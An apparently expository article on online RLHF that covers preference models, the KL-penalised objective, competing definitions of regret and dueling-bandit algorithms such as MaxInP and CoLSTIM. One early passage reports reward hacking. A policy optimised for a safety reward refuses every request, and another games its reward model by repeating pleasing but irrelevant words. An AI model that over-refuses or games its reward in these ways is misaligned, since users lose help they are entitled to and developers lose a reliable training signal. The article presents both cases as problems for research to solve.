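# Online learning in RLHF: regret, rounds of preference feedback and repeated deployment

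## How online RLHF works, round by round

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model, usually a language model, on people's choices between its answers. A person reads two answers to the same request and picks the better one. A developer uses many such choices to estimate which qualities people favour, then adjusts the model to produce more answers with those qualities. In online RLHF, people then compare new answers from the adjusted model, the developer adjusts it again, and the cycle repeats.

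Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides the basic pipeline into three steps. Developers train a language model to follow instructions, collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, and then optimise the language model against that reward model. RLHF was first used mostly for control problems and became widely known through ChatGPT. It is now one part of post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into a usable assistant. Lambert shows the effect of post-training with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, which has had no post-training, gives the name and then continues with internet text about Florida, executive orders and the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which has had RLHF and other post-training, answers in two sentences and stops.

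### Labels and the hidden reward

A user submits a text prompt x, and the model returns a text response y. The model generates the response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the probability of a complete response is the product of its token probabilities. The model is therefore a policy, π(y | x), which assigns a probability to each possible response to a prompt.

Preference feedback gives little information about a policy. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example from PRISM, a dataset of human judgements on many language models. Asked who the South African president is, one model answered "Jacob Zuma", while another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source. The rater preferred the second, longer answer. The label records that preference but not how strong it was, or whether the rater cared about the name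 or the advice to check a source. Developers accept this loss of information because, as Liu, Shi and Sun point out, people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

To get from labels to something a developer can optimise, most of the literature assumes the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Each response has a hidden reward r, and response a beats response b with probability

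P(a beats b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

A prompt might have three possible responses, A, B and C, with hidden rewards of 2, 1 and 0. A beats B with probability σ(1), about 0.73, and B beats C with the same probability. A beats C with probability σ(2), about 0.88, so even a rater who follows the preference model exactly will prefer C to A in about one of every eight comparisons.

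Only differences between rewards enter the formula. Rewards of 102, 101 and 100 would produce the same labels, so comparisons can't reveal the absolute level, however many are collected. They can be used to estimate the differences. If A wins 73 of 100 comparisons with B, the best-fitting estimate of the gap between their rewards is ln(73/27), or about 0.99, close to the true value of 1. A reward model does the same estimation for responses in general. Developers typically take a pretrained language model, replace its final layer with one that outputs a single number, and train it to maximise the sum of log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)) over all labelled pairs. The basic version assumes that all raters apply the same hidden reward. Liu, Shi and Sun doubt that this holds for real annotators, who differ in expertise, attention and values.

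### The objective and its optimum

It might seem that the developer should now train the policy to produce whatever scores highest. In practice that goes wrong, because the reward model is an estimate and a policy under strong optimisation drifts towards its errors. Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, give two examples: a policy that maximises a reward for safety tends to refuse every request, and a policy can raise its score by repeating pleasing but irrelevant words. The usual remedy is a penalty for leaving a reference policy π_ref, typically the model as it stood after instruction training:

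J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − (1/η) · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here E is the average over prompts and the policy's own responses. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π/π_ref) over those responses; it is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they differ more. The penalty's coefficient is 1/η, so a large η means a weak penalty. Liu, Shi and Sun write τ for this coefficient, others write β, and Xiong and colleagues write η, which is the inverse of the η used here.

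This objective has an exact solution. For a given prompt, J is the average of r − (1/η) log(π/π_ref), which equals (1/η) times the average of log(π_ref · e^(ηr)/π). Let Z be the sum of π_ref · e^(ηr) over all responses, and define

π_opt(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · e^(η·r(x, y)) / Z(x).

Then J = (1/η) · [log Z − KL(π ‖ π_opt)]. Only the KL divergence depends on π, and it reaches its minimum of zero when π equals π_opt. The best policy is therefore π_opt, which multiplies the reference probability of each response by e^(η·reward) and rescales the results to sum to one.

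For A, B and C, with a uniform reference policy and η = 1, the weights are e², e and 1, so the optimal policy π_opt gives the three responses probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. It scores about 1.31, compared with 1.00 for the unchanged reference policy. A policy that always produced A would score about 0.90, because a penalty of ln 3 would be subtracted from its reward of 2. With a stronger penalty (η = 0.1), the optimal policy stays near uniform (0.37, 0.33, 0.30), while with a weaker one (η = 5) it places more than 99% of the probability on A.

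Developers cannot compute π_opt directly for a language model because Z is a sum over every possible text, so they approximate it with gradient steps. A popular shortcut, direct preference optimisation (DPO), inverts the formula to write the reward as (1/η) log(π/π_ref) plus a constant that cancels in any comparison. DPO can therefore fit the policy to the labels without a separate reward model.

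### One round

An online training run repeats the following steps T times.

1. A prompt arrives, either from a stored collection or from a user.
2. The interim policy, meaning the version of the model in use at that moment, produces two responses.
3. A person picks the better response.
4. The developer adds the prompt, the two responses and the label to the data gathered so far.
5. The developer updates the reward model on the data, where the method uses one, and then updates the policy.
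6. The updated policy becomes the interim policy for the next round.

*Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) describes the loop with one prompt per round. The mathematics doesn't fix the length of a round, though, so one round could last a week and include many comparisons.

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, compares several regimes that differ in how often the model is updated with new feedback, all on one pipeline. The experiments start from a Gemma model with nine billion parameters and use 200,000 training prompts in batches of 64, with two responses and one choice per prompt. A reward model replaces human raters during the run. It is built on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. For each pair of responses, it computes a Bradley–Terry probability and samples the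 choice from it. Results obtained with such simulators apply to people only to the extent that people choose in a similar way.

In offline RLHF, the initial policy generates every response. The developer collects all the labels, fits one reward model, and optimises the policy against it. In periodic RLHF, the developer stops at intervals (every 400 batches in these experiments), fits a new reward model to all the data so far, and trains a new policy from the initial model. That policy then generates the responses for the next 400 batches. In online RLHF, the developer slightly adjusts both the reward model and the policy after every batch, and the adjusted policy generates the responses for the next batch. With 64 prompts per batch, 200,000 prompts make 3,125 batches, so the three methods differ greatly in how many versions of the policy contribute data.

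| Regime | Policy that writes the responses | Versions contributing data over 200,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | The initial policy throughout | 1 |
| Periodic | The latest retrained policy | 8 |
| Online | The policy as adjusted after the previous batch | 3,125 |

According to Asghari and colleagues, periodic training improves on offline training by more as the interval shrinks, but each interval requires training from scratch and the computing cost soon becomes onerous. Incremental updates avoid that cost. (How large the gain from online training is, and what keeps the updates stable, are separate matters.)

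The literature uses "online" more loosely than this table suggests. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) observe in *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* that many methods that nominally follow the loop complete it only once or a few times, with large batches. These methods, often called "iterative", belong with periodic RLHF. Xiong and colleagues also analyse a hybrid setting, in which online rounds start with an existing offline dataset. They keep the reference policy fixed, whereas Asghari and colleagues penalise distance from a moving average of the policy's recent parameters, so the reference changes as the policy is updated.

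### What changes when training runs in rounds

Each version of the policy determines which comparisons the next version can learn from. Suppose the interim policy draws its two responses independently. With the uniform reference policy, 44% of rounds compare C with something else. With the optimal policy for η = 1, only 16% do, and in 51% of rounds the two responses are identical, so the label carries no information. Language models rarely repeat a long text word for word, but Asghari and colleagues still guard against it by sampling each token from the five most probable ones when they gather labels. They use the single most probable token only when they measure performance.

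The concentration of data is partly a benefit, because labels accumulate on the responses that the current model gives. An offline reward model's data come from the reference policy, so its estimates are least reliable on the unfamiliar responses that optimisation pushes the new policy towards. Xiong and colleagues argue that existing offline methods would need a dataset covering the whole space of prompts and responses to be sure of reaching the optimum, and the number of possible responses grows exponentially with length. Online data ease this problem but may introduce bias. Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul (2018) note in *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* that how often a learner compares a given pair depends on its earlier results, so the observed win rate for that pair may be a biased estimate of the true probability.

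Showing someone a poor response can also matter in itself, depending on who reads it. Liu, Chen and colleagues distinguish two situations. When a company pays annotators, the quality of the responses they see hardly matters, as long as their labels lead to a good final policy at low cost. When a deployed product learns from its own users, every response matters because each user came for an answer. They observe that ChatGPT sometimes asks users to choose between two responses while keeping both at a high standard. In the running example, a round that shows A beside C to confirm which is better gives someone an answer two units of reward below the best available. Regret is the running total of such shortfalls, and it has several competing definitions.

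Finally, the learner cannot learn the reward of a response that the policy never produces. Suppose the reference policy produces A once in a million draws and splits the rest of its probability evenly between B and C. At η = 20, the optimal policy would produce A 99.9% of the time. But at two draws a round, the reference policy would need half a million rounds on average to produce A once, and comparisons between B and C provide no information about A's reward.

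Xie and colleagues formalize this intuition in a theorem about online DPO, which samples both responses from the current policy and does nothing else to encourage variety. They construct a problem with only two responses and a reference policy that rarely produces the better one. In the notation used above, for η greater than about 11.5 and any number of rounds up to ½ · e^(η/8), there is a constant probability that every policy in the run falls short of the optimum by at least 1/8. That limit is about 260 rounds at η = 50 and about 134,000 at η = 100. The theorem concerns an unfavourable reference policy and does not predict what happens with a typical one, but it does show that sampling fresh responses from the current model is not always enough by itself. The difficulty is also specific to weak penalties. When the penalty is strong (small η), a response that is rare under the reference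 policy remains rare under the optimum, so a learner that misses it loses little.

### Where the formulation came from

The mathematics of these rounds comes from the study of bandit problems, which predates large language models. In the standard version, a learner has several options, called arms after the levers of slot machines. In each round it picks one arm and sees a numerical reward for that arm alone. It must divide its rounds between arms that have given high rewards and arms it has barely tried.

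Yue and Joachims (2009), in *Interactively Optimizing Information Retrieval Systems as a Dueling Bandits Problem*, replaced the numerical reward with a comparison. They studied search engines, whose users don't score a page of results. An engine can instead interleave the results of two ranking functions on one page, and clicks then indicate which function served the user better. In a dueling bandit, the learner picks two options per round and sees only which one won. Yue and Joachims wanted a learner that would eventually find a nearly optimal ranking function and "never show clearly bad results in the process". They also objected to learning from stored usage logs, because a learner with no control over what users saw must train on biased data. The current case against offline RLHF is similar.

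Their algorithm keeps a current ranking function, compares it with a version altered slightly in a random direction, and takes a step in that direction if the altered version wins. Under smoothness assumptions on the hidden value function, they proved that expected total regret over T rounds grows no faster than T^(3/4), so the average regret per round falls towards zero. They tested the algorithm on synthetic functions and on simulated users issuing queries from a Microsoft web-search dataset.

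*The K-armed Dueling Bandits Problem*, by Yue, Broder and colleagues (conference paper 2009, journal version 2012), covers the case of a finite list of options. Their standard example is a search system newly installed at a company, which must learn which of its K built-in ranking functions suits the company's documents. They recommend comparisons wherever absolute scores have no natural scale, as with the taste of food, and give Bradley–Terry as one model that satisfies their assumptions.

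According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries* (2024), Dudík and colleagues first added context to dueling bandits in 2015, letting the best option vary with the situation; Saha in 2021 and Bengs and colleagues in 2022 extended the guarantees, with Bengs and colleagues covering large sets of options described by numerical features. Liu, Chen and colleagues explicitly treat the prompt as the context, two responses as the arms, and the annotator as the one who decides the duel.

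Online RLHF inherited some assumptions along with its mathematics. In the standard setting, as Busa-Fekete and colleagues describe it, the probability that one arm beats another stays the same over time, regardless of what happened in earlier rounds. Many RLHF methods likewise treat prompts as independent, so they assume that the response a user receives today doesn't affect what that user asks or prefers tomorrow. This simplification is reasonable for paid raters working through a fixed list of prompts, but much riskier for a product with returning users.

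The KL penalty, however, departs from the older theory. A dueling-bandit learner that has found the best arm can compare it with itself indefinitely and incur no further regret. With the penalty, the learner has no single arm to settle on. In the example with η = 1, a policy with nothing left to learn still produces C in about 9% of its responses.

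## Choosing which loss to count as regret

Each round adds a loss to regret. Researchers define this loss in several ways, and a learner that does well under one definition can do badly under another.

In the table, r_best is the hidden reward of the best response to the current prompt, and r₁ and r₂ are the rewards of the two responses in the round. J is the KL-penalised objective and π_t is the interim policy. Preference regret compares the interim policy's response y with a response z from a comparison policy. The last column gives the loss when B and C appear together in the running example, where A, B and C have rewards of 2, 1 and 0.

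| Measure | Loss in one round | Who bears it | Loss for B and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average regret | r_best − (r₁ + r₂)/2 | Someone who needs both responses to be good | 1.5 |
| Weak regret | r_best − max(r₁, r₂) | Someone who uses only the better response | 1 |
| KL-regularised regret | J(π_opt) − J(π_t) | The reader, plus a developer who wants to stay near the reference policy | 1.21, if the policy splits evenly between B and C and η = 1 |
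| Preference regret | P(best beats z) − P(y beats z) | A developer whose model is judged by its win rate | 0.15, if y is B and z is C |

### Average and weak regret

*On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* (Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes, 2026) describes average and weak regret as the two standard measures for dueling bandits. The better of two responses is at least as good as their average, so weak regret never exceeds average regret, and an upper bound on average regret also holds for weak regret. A bound on weak regret may not hold for average regret, because a learner that shows A beside C in every round has no weak regret, yet its average regret grows by one unit per round.

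The right measure of regret depends on how people use the two options. Chen and Frazier (2017), in *Dueling Bandits with Weak Regret*, give the example of a food-delivery app that recommends restaurants. A customer loses nothing as long as her favourite is on the list, so weak regret is appropriate. Average regret is a better fit when a search engine interleaves the results of two ranking functions, because the poorer function's results take up space on the page and the user would be better off if the best function supplied them all.

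A chatbot user who receives two answers side by side can ignore the worse one only if she recognises it. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a user shown A and C chooses C about 12% of the time. If she then relies on the answer she chose, her expected loss is 0.12 × 2, or about 0.24, which is between the weak regret of 0 and the average regret of 1.

The two measures can rank the same pair of learners in opposite orders. Suppose one learner shows A beside C for 100 rounds, while another shows B beside C for 40 rounds and then two copies of A for the remaining 60. The first learner has a higher average regret than the second (100 versus 60) but a lower weak regret (0 versus 40).

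Chen and Frazier designed their algorithms around this difference. Their Winner Stays algorithm for weak regret scores each arm by its wins minus its losses and shows the two arms with the highest scores, favouring those from the previous duel when scores are tied. Weak regret here counts one unit of loss whenever the best arm is missing from the pair. They prove that if one arm beats each of the others more than half the time, the expected total stays below a constant, however long the algorithm runs. But the algorithm never pairs an arm with itself, so it loses a unit in every round under their stricter measure, which counts one unit unless both arms are the best one. A second version therefore alternates exploration with longer and longer stretches in which it pairs the current winner with itself and ignores the feedback, and its strict regret grows only with the logarithm of T.

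A constant bound can still be large. When the arms have a consistent order, the bound on weak regret includes a factor of 1/(2p − 1)⁶, where p is the lowest probability that a better arm beats a worse one. This factor is one million when p = 0.55.

The term "strong regret" can also mislead because its meaning varies between papers. Chen and Frazier use it for their strict measure, whose reward-based version is the average regret in the table. Busa-Fekete and colleagues use it for the loss on the worse of the two arms, which would be 2 on the reward scale for B and C.

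### Measures that depend on the policy

KL-regularised regret depends on the probabilities the interim policy π_t assigns to responses, not on which two it draws. The loss in round t equals (1/η) · KL(π_t ‖ π_opt), which follows from the identity used to derive the optimal policy π_opt.

This can also reverse the ranking of two policies. At η = 1, a policy that always produces A has no average regret, but its KL-regularised regret is about 0.41 per round because it is so far from the uniform reference policy. The unchanged reference policy has an average regret of 1 per round but a KL-regularised regret of only 0.31. π_opt has no KL-regularised regret, but its average regret is about 0.42 in every round because it sometimes produces B and C.

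Bounds on the two quantities therefore limit different losses. Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2025) prove in *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* that KL-regularised regret can grow as slowly as the logarithm of T. A run that meets their bound may still have average regret that grows in proportion to T.

Preference regret measures the loss in win probability. In *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) take the probability that the best policy would beat a fixed comparison policy and subtract the probability that the interim policy beats the same comparison policy. If the comparison policy produces C and the interim policy produces B, the loss is σ(2) − σ(1), or about 0.15.

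The loss in win probability depends heavily on the response used for comparison. Against a response with a reward of −5, A wins 99.9% of the time and B wins 99.8%, so producing B instead of A lowers the win probability by less than 0.002. B's reward is still one unit below that of the best answer, and a developer who reports only a win rate over a weak baseline can miss that difference.

Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern in an experiment with an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, using a reward model in place of human raters. They trained the Llama model with iterative DPO in two ways, either drawing both responses in each comparison from the latest policy or drawing one of them from the initial model. The two policies had similar win rates against the initial model but substantially different average rewards. When one response came from the initial model, the win rate was 86%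 in the second iteration and 89% in the third, while the distribution of rewards barely changed.

A stronger opponent makes the measure more sensitive, but changing opponents during a run changes the measure's scale. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses preference regret with a comparison policy and resets that policy to the current one at fixed intervals. If a reset changes the opponent from C to A, the loss for producing B rises from 0.15 to 0.23, although the interim policy is no worse than before.

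### Training and deployment

The difference between paid annotators and users with their own purposes suggests a division of the whole process. Li, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Efficient RLHF Pipeline*, separate a training stage from a deployment stage and give each its own measure. In training, only the final policy π matters, and they measure its expected shortfall over the distribution of prompts:

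SubOpt(π) = E[r_best(x) − r(x, π(x))].

In deployment, the model answers users while it gathers feedback from them, so Li and colleagues average the regret of the two responses in each round and add up these averages over all T rounds. Ji and colleagues (2024) instead counted the loss on only one of the two responses. Under that measure, a learner can give its best answer in the response that counts and experiment freely with the other. Li and colleagues reject this measure for deployment because a user sees both responses.

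Bandit theory calls the loss of the final recommendation simple regret. *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits* (Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz, 2008) contrasts it with cumulative regret using two kinds of trial. In a trial of treatments for a severe disease, the test subjects are patients, so every wrong treatment counts and cumulative regret is the right measure. A cosmetics company that tests several formulas for a cream before selling one cares only about the quality of the cream it sells, so simple regret is the right measure.

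Sample complexity is a related measure for the training stage. It is the number of comparisons a learner makes before it stops and names the best arm, with an error probability of at most a chosen δ. As Busa-Fekete and colleagues point out, this measure counts every comparison equally, however bad the two arms are. That suits a developer who pays annotators per label.

Low simple regret does not imply low cumulative regret. Suppose a learner shows A with B, A with C and B with C, 333 times each, and then recommends the response that won most often. A beats B with probability 0.73, so the chance that A fails to win a majority of their 333 comparisons is below one in a trillion, and the final recommendation is almost certainly right. But the learner has accumulated an average regret of 999 units over the 999 rounds. That regret is harmless if the responses were read by paid annotators, but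 a serious failing if they were read by customers.

Conversely, Bubeck and colleagues prove, for bandits with numerical rewards and at least three arms, that a tighter guarantee on cumulative regret raises the lower bound on simple regret. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) gives a compact form of the result, which states that simple regret after n rounds is at least e^(−C·R_n), where R_n is the expected cumulative regret and C is a positive constant. An algorithm with the best possible cumulative regret tries each inferior arm only about log n times, so it gathers little evidence against those arms, and the chance that it recommends one of them shrinks no faster than a power of n. If it tried every arm equally often, that chance would shrink exponentially.

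This applies to long runs. Bubeck and colleagues also show, in theory and in simulations, that algorithms designed for low cumulative regret can make better recommendations than equal sampling when n is small or moderate. RLHF has an enormous number of possible responses and comparatively few labels, so a developer can't assume that spreading comparisons evenly is the better way to train.

A learner that identifies the best arm quickly can also have low cumulative regret if it then stops experimenting. Busa-Fekete and colleagues describe "explore-then-exploit" algorithms, which search for the best arm and afterwards compare it only with itself. If T is known in advance, the designer sets the permitted probability of error to 1/T. In the running example, a mistake adds at most 2 units of regret per round for at most T rounds, so this adds at most 2 units to expected regret. Nearly all the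 regret comes from the search, where the number of comparisons limits it.

### From cumulative regret to a final policy

A bound on cumulative regret also guarantees a good final policy, provided that the developer chooses it in a particular way. After T rounds there are T interim policies. If the developer picks one of them uniformly at random, its expected shortfall is

(1/T) · [SubOpt(π₁) + … + SubOpt(π_T)] = R(T)/T,

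where R(T) is the cumulative shortfall of the interim policies. If R(T) is at most 10√T, the expected shortfall is at most 10/√T, so 10,000 rounds are enough to bring it down to 0.1. Researchers call this online-to-batch conversion. Chen and colleagues use it in their theory, where the output of each training run is a random draw from its interim policies.

Averaging the T interim policies also works. If a policy gives each response the mean of its probabilities under those policies, its reward is exactly the mean of theirs. With a KL penalty, its objective is at least the mean of theirs, because KL divergence is convex and so mixing policies never raises it above the average of their separate divergences. This argument doesn't apply to averaging neural-network parameters, which can produce quite different probabilities. Li and colleagues instead average the estimated rewards over all rounds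 and choose the response with the highest average.

Their bounds for the two stages fit this conversion. For rewards that are linear in d features, and ignoring logarithmic factors, they bound the deployment regret by a multiple of d√(κT) and the shortfall after active training by a multiple of d√(κ/T), where κ is the largest value of 1/σ′ over the reward gaps that can occur. Dividing the deployment bound by T gives the training bound, so these upper bounds do not show any advantage from letting the training algorithm show bad responses.

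Weak regret does not convert in the same way. The learner that always shows A beside C has zero weak regret, but a response drawn at random from those it has shown is C half the time. The bound guarantees that each pair included a good response, but it does not identify which one was good.

Developers would rarely release a random interim version. In Chen and colleagues' main experiment, three successive versions had win rates of 62.5%, 68.2% and 73.3% on held-out prompts. A random draw would average 68.0%, so a developer would choose the last version. Zhang and colleagues' algorithm likewise returns the policy from the final update. But a cumulative bound limits the sum of the losses, so a run can satisfy it even if its last version is poor. To rely on the last version, a developer needs either a separate proof or a direct evaluation.

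### What sublinear regret guarantees

The goal in most theoretical papers is sublinear regret, meaning R(T)/T approaches zero as T grows. Ben Yahmed and colleagues interpret this as the learner eventually finding the best arm and choosing it consistently. More exactly, if total average regret is at most R, then at most R/ε rounds can have a loss greater than ε. If the bound is 10√T, at most 2,000 of the first 10,000 rounds can have a loss greater than 0.5, and at most 20,000 of the first million. The permitted share falls from 20% to 2%, but the permitted number rises tenfold, which matters to a company that must answer for each bad response.

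The sum also doesn't show how the losses are distributed. A total of 1,000 units over 10,000 rounds could mean a loss of 0.1 in every round, or 500 rounds with two copies of C and perfect responses in the rest. A single response with a reward of −98, shown once beside A, adds 50 units of average regret, as much as 100 rounds that show A beside B. If that response gave dangerous medical advice, few people would consider it equivalent to those 100 rounds. Developers who want to prevent such responses need a separate limit on them.

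Regret is also measured against a benchmark, so a policy can have low regret because the benchmark is weak. With a strong KL penalty (η = 0.1), a policy in the running example can have zero KL-regularised regret and an average reward of only 1.07, barely above the reference policy's 1.00. Even the best response is best only under the reward behind people's choices, so if raters favour confident answers over correct ones, a learner with no regret will too.

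All of these measures assume that a single, fixed reward explains the feedback. If preferences form a cycle, there may be no best response to use as the benchmark. When raters may misreport, some researchers compare the learner with the best rater instead. If the model changes what its users want, the benchmark has to include that effect.

### Regret as a model of human judgement

In *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) use "regret" in a different sense, to explain why a person prefers one piece of reasoning to another. They argue that someone reading an unfinished solution imagines how it will continue and compares that with what the writer could have done instead. Their method, Regret-based Preference Optimization (RePO), therefore scores each step by how far its expected outcome falls short of the best outcome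 achievable from that point. Under a Bradley–Terry-style formula, the reasoning with the smaller shortfall is more likely to be preferred.

RePO replaces the hidden reward in the preference model with regret, as a hypothesis about the rater, whereas online learning uses regret to score the learner, and the rater need not have any notion of it. Kim and colleagues acknowledge the difference in a footnote. Their method learns from a fixed set of preferences, so "regret minimization" in their title does not refer to a bound on losses to people over repeated rounds.

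## Choosing which two responses to compare

To minimise average regret, a learner needs pairs in which both responses are good and the label gives new information about the rewards. These aims conflict, because comparing two copies of the best response adds no regret but gives no information. Most theory about this conflict leaves out the KL penalty, so regret is measured against the best response to each prompt.

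### One round with linear rewards

The best-studied case assumes that rewards are linear. A known function φ turns each prompt x and response y into d numbers, called features, and the reward is r(x, y) = θ · φ(x, y), where θ is an unknown vector of weights. A reward model has this form if training changes only its final layer. Papers usually assume that the vectors φ(x, y) and θ each have length at most 1, so rewards lie between −1 and 1.

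Saha and Gopalan (2020) proposed an algorithm for this case, Maximum-Informative-Pair (MaxInP), in *Regret Minimization in Stochastic Contextual Dueling Bandits*. Later papers usually cite the published version, Saha (2021). After a start-up phase of random comparisons, each round has five steps.

1. The learner fits an estimate θ̂ by maximum likelihood. This is logistic regression on the feature differences z = φ(x, y₁) − φ(x, y₂) of all past pairs.
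2. It computes how uncertain it is about each possible pair. If V is the sum of zzᵀ over past comparisons, the uncertainty of a pair with difference z is w(z) = √(zᵀV⁻¹z).
3. It builds a confidence region around θ̂ with radius ρ, chosen so that the true θ lies inside with high probability. The estimated reward gap of any pair is then wrong by at most ρ · w(z).
4. It keeps every response that could still be the best, meaning that no rival's estimated lead over it exceeds ρ · w(z). From these plausible winners it shows the two with the largest w.
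5. It observes the label, adds zzᵀ to V, and moves on to the next prompt.

The uncertainty w behaves like a standard error. If the learner has compared one pair n times and has no other relevant comparisons, then w = 1/√n. Comparisons of other pairs can also reduce w. Suppose A, B and C each have a separate feature, and the learner has compared A with B 100 times and B with C 100 times. Then w for A and C is √(1/100 + 1/100), about 0.14, although nobody has compared them directly.

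The radius ρ is about κ√(d log T), up to a constant. The factor κ appears because the learner estimates win probabilities from the labels and has to convert them into reward gaps. Between two equally good responses, an error of 0.01 in the win probability becomes an error of 0.04 in the gap. When the gap is 2, the sigmoid is flatter and the same error becomes about 0.095.

### Why regret grows with √T

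The proof bounds the loss in each round by the uncertainty about the chosen pair, then shows that this uncertainty can't stay high for long.

Let y* be the best response, y one of the two that the learner shows, and z the difference between their features. Both y* and y are plausible winners, so the estimated lead of y* over y is at most ρ · w(z). The estimate is wrong by at most ρ · w(z), so the true lead is at most 2ρ · w(z). The learner shows the most uncertain pair of plausible winners, so w(z) is at most w_t, the uncertainty of that pair. The same argument applies to the other response, so the average regret of round t is at most 2ρ · w_t.

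The next step is to bound the total uncertainty, which is the sum of all the w_t². Each comparison multiplies the determinant of V by 1 + w_t². All feature differences have length at most 2, so after T rounds the determinant is at most (4T/d)^d, and its logarithm is at most d · log(4T/d). Once the start-up phase has brought w_t below 1, log(1 + w_t²) is at least half of w_t², so the sum is at most about 2d · log T. Intuitively, the features have only d dimensions, and each comparison in one direction reduces the uncertainty of later comparisons in that direction.

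Finally, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality turns a bound on the sum of squares into a bound on the sum:

R(T) ≤ 2ρ · (w₁ + … + w_T) ≤ 2ρ · √(T · (w₁² + … + w_T²)) ≈ κ√d · √(dT) = κ·d·√T,

where the approximation drops constants and logarithms. One factor of √d comes from the size of the confidence region and the other from the number of directions left to explore.

### The lower bound

No algorithm can improve on √T regret in the worst case, because some reward gaps are too small to detect in T rounds but large enough to add up. If T = 10,000 and two responses differ in reward by 1/√T, or 0.01, the better one wins 50.25% of comparisons. Even if the learner spends every round on this pair, chance alone moves the observed win rate by about half a percentage point, so the learner can't reliably tell which response is better. Showing both throughout adds 0.005 to the regret per round, or 50 in total.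 Committing early to one of them adds up to 100 if the choice is wrong, which happens nearly half the time. Either way, the regret is of order √T.

Saha and Gopalan prove their lower bound by a reduction from ordinary bandits with numerical rewards. The rewards have Gumbel noise, which follows a bell-shaped but lopsided distribution. The difference between two independent Gumbel variables follows the logistic distribution, so the arm with the higher noisy reward wins with exactly the Bradley–Terry probability. A dueling algorithm can therefore be used on the ordinary problem by playing its two arms in consecutive rounds and telling it only which reward was larger. T duels with average regret R become 2T ordinary rounds with regret 2R. A known lower bound for the ordinary problem therefore implies a lower bound of √(dT) on dueling regret, up to a constant, when T is at least d².

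The papers agree on √T but not on the factor that depends on d. *Feel-Good Thompson Sampling for Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Li, Zhao and Gu, 2024) credits Saha with a lower bound of d√T, while Ben Yahmed and colleagues credit it to Li, Zhao and Gu. The 2020 preprint proves only √(dT). *Stochastic Contextual Dueling Bandits under Linear Stochastic Transitivity Models* (Bengs, Saha and Hüllermeier, 2022) proves a lower bound of d√T if each feature can range separately between −1 and 1, and √(dT) if the whole feature vector has length at most 1.

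Regret can also depend on K, the number of candidates per prompt. A second algorithm by Saha and Gopalan, Stagewise-Adaptive-Duel (Sta'D), has regret of order κ√(dT · log K). This is better than κ·d·√T when K is small, but the advantage disappears once K approaches 2^d. For moderate d, language models have far more possible responses than that, but a developer who first samples 16 candidates and then chooses among them has K = 16.

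The lower bounds of Bengs and colleagues hold for weak regret, so counting only the better of the two responses doesn't improve the worst case. Chen and Frazier's constant bound on weak regret doesn't contradict this, because it assumes a fixed list of arms and a fixed margin between them. The lower bounds allow margins too small to detect in T rounds.

### A response compared with itself

If both responses are the same, z is zero and the predicted win probability is σ(0) = 1/2 for every θ, so the label gives no information about θ. The comparison also adds nothing to V, so the learner's uncertainty about other pairs doesn't change.

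Near-copies are almost as uninformative as exact copies. A comparison adds zzᵀ to V, so halving the distance between two responses' features cuts the information in that direction to a quarter. Paraphrases of the same answer may have nearly the same features despite their different wording.

Yet a learner has to be able to show the same response twice, or it would keep adding regret after it had found the best one. MaxInP needs no special rule for this. It shows two different responses while several are plausible winners. When only A remains plausible, the only pair it can form is A with A, so it stops adding regret to gather information it no longer needs. Ben Yahmed and colleagues get a similar effect by choosing both responses together. Their algorithm picks the pair with the highest total of the two estimated rewards plus a bonus for uncertainty about the gap between them. An identical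 pair gets no bonus, so the algorithm is less likely to choose one early on, when the bonuses for other pairs are large.

### Rules for choosing the pair

MaxInP considers only responses that might be best, but chooses among them without regard to how good they look. Other rules pick a leader first and then a challenger. Suppose that by chance B has won five of nine comparisons with A and six of nine with C, and that ρ = 3. The estimates put B ahead of A by 0.22 and ahead of C by 0.69, but all three responses might still be best. MaxInP shows A and C, the pair whose difference is most uncertain, at an average regret of 1. A leader–challenger rule starts with B, the current favourite, and adds the response with the largest optimistic estimate of its lead over B. That estimate is 0.78 for A and 0.31 for C, so the rule shows B and A, at an average regret of 0.5.

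Bengs and colleagues' CoLSTIM algorithm uses a rule of this kind. To pick the leader, it adds random noise to each estimated reward, scaled by that estimate's uncertainty, and takes the highest, though later papers often describe this choice as greedy. The noise can be arbitrarily small without weakening the guarantee, because the optimistic choice of challenger already provides exploration. Regret is of order d√T · log T for a fixed κ. The proof requires that the candidates' features span all d dimensions and that the learner knows the function that converts reward gaps into win probabilities, which need not be the Bradley–Terry sigmoid.

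Speed is a strong argument for this rule. In simulations with 50 candidates and ten features, CoLSTIM took about 7 seconds to choose the pairs over a whole run, while MaxInP took more than 150, not counting the time to fit the rewards. *Neural Dueling Bandits* (2024), which replaces the linear reward with a neural network, uses a truly greedy leader and an optimistic challenger, also for speed, since with 50 candidates the learner checks 49 pairs instead of 1,225.

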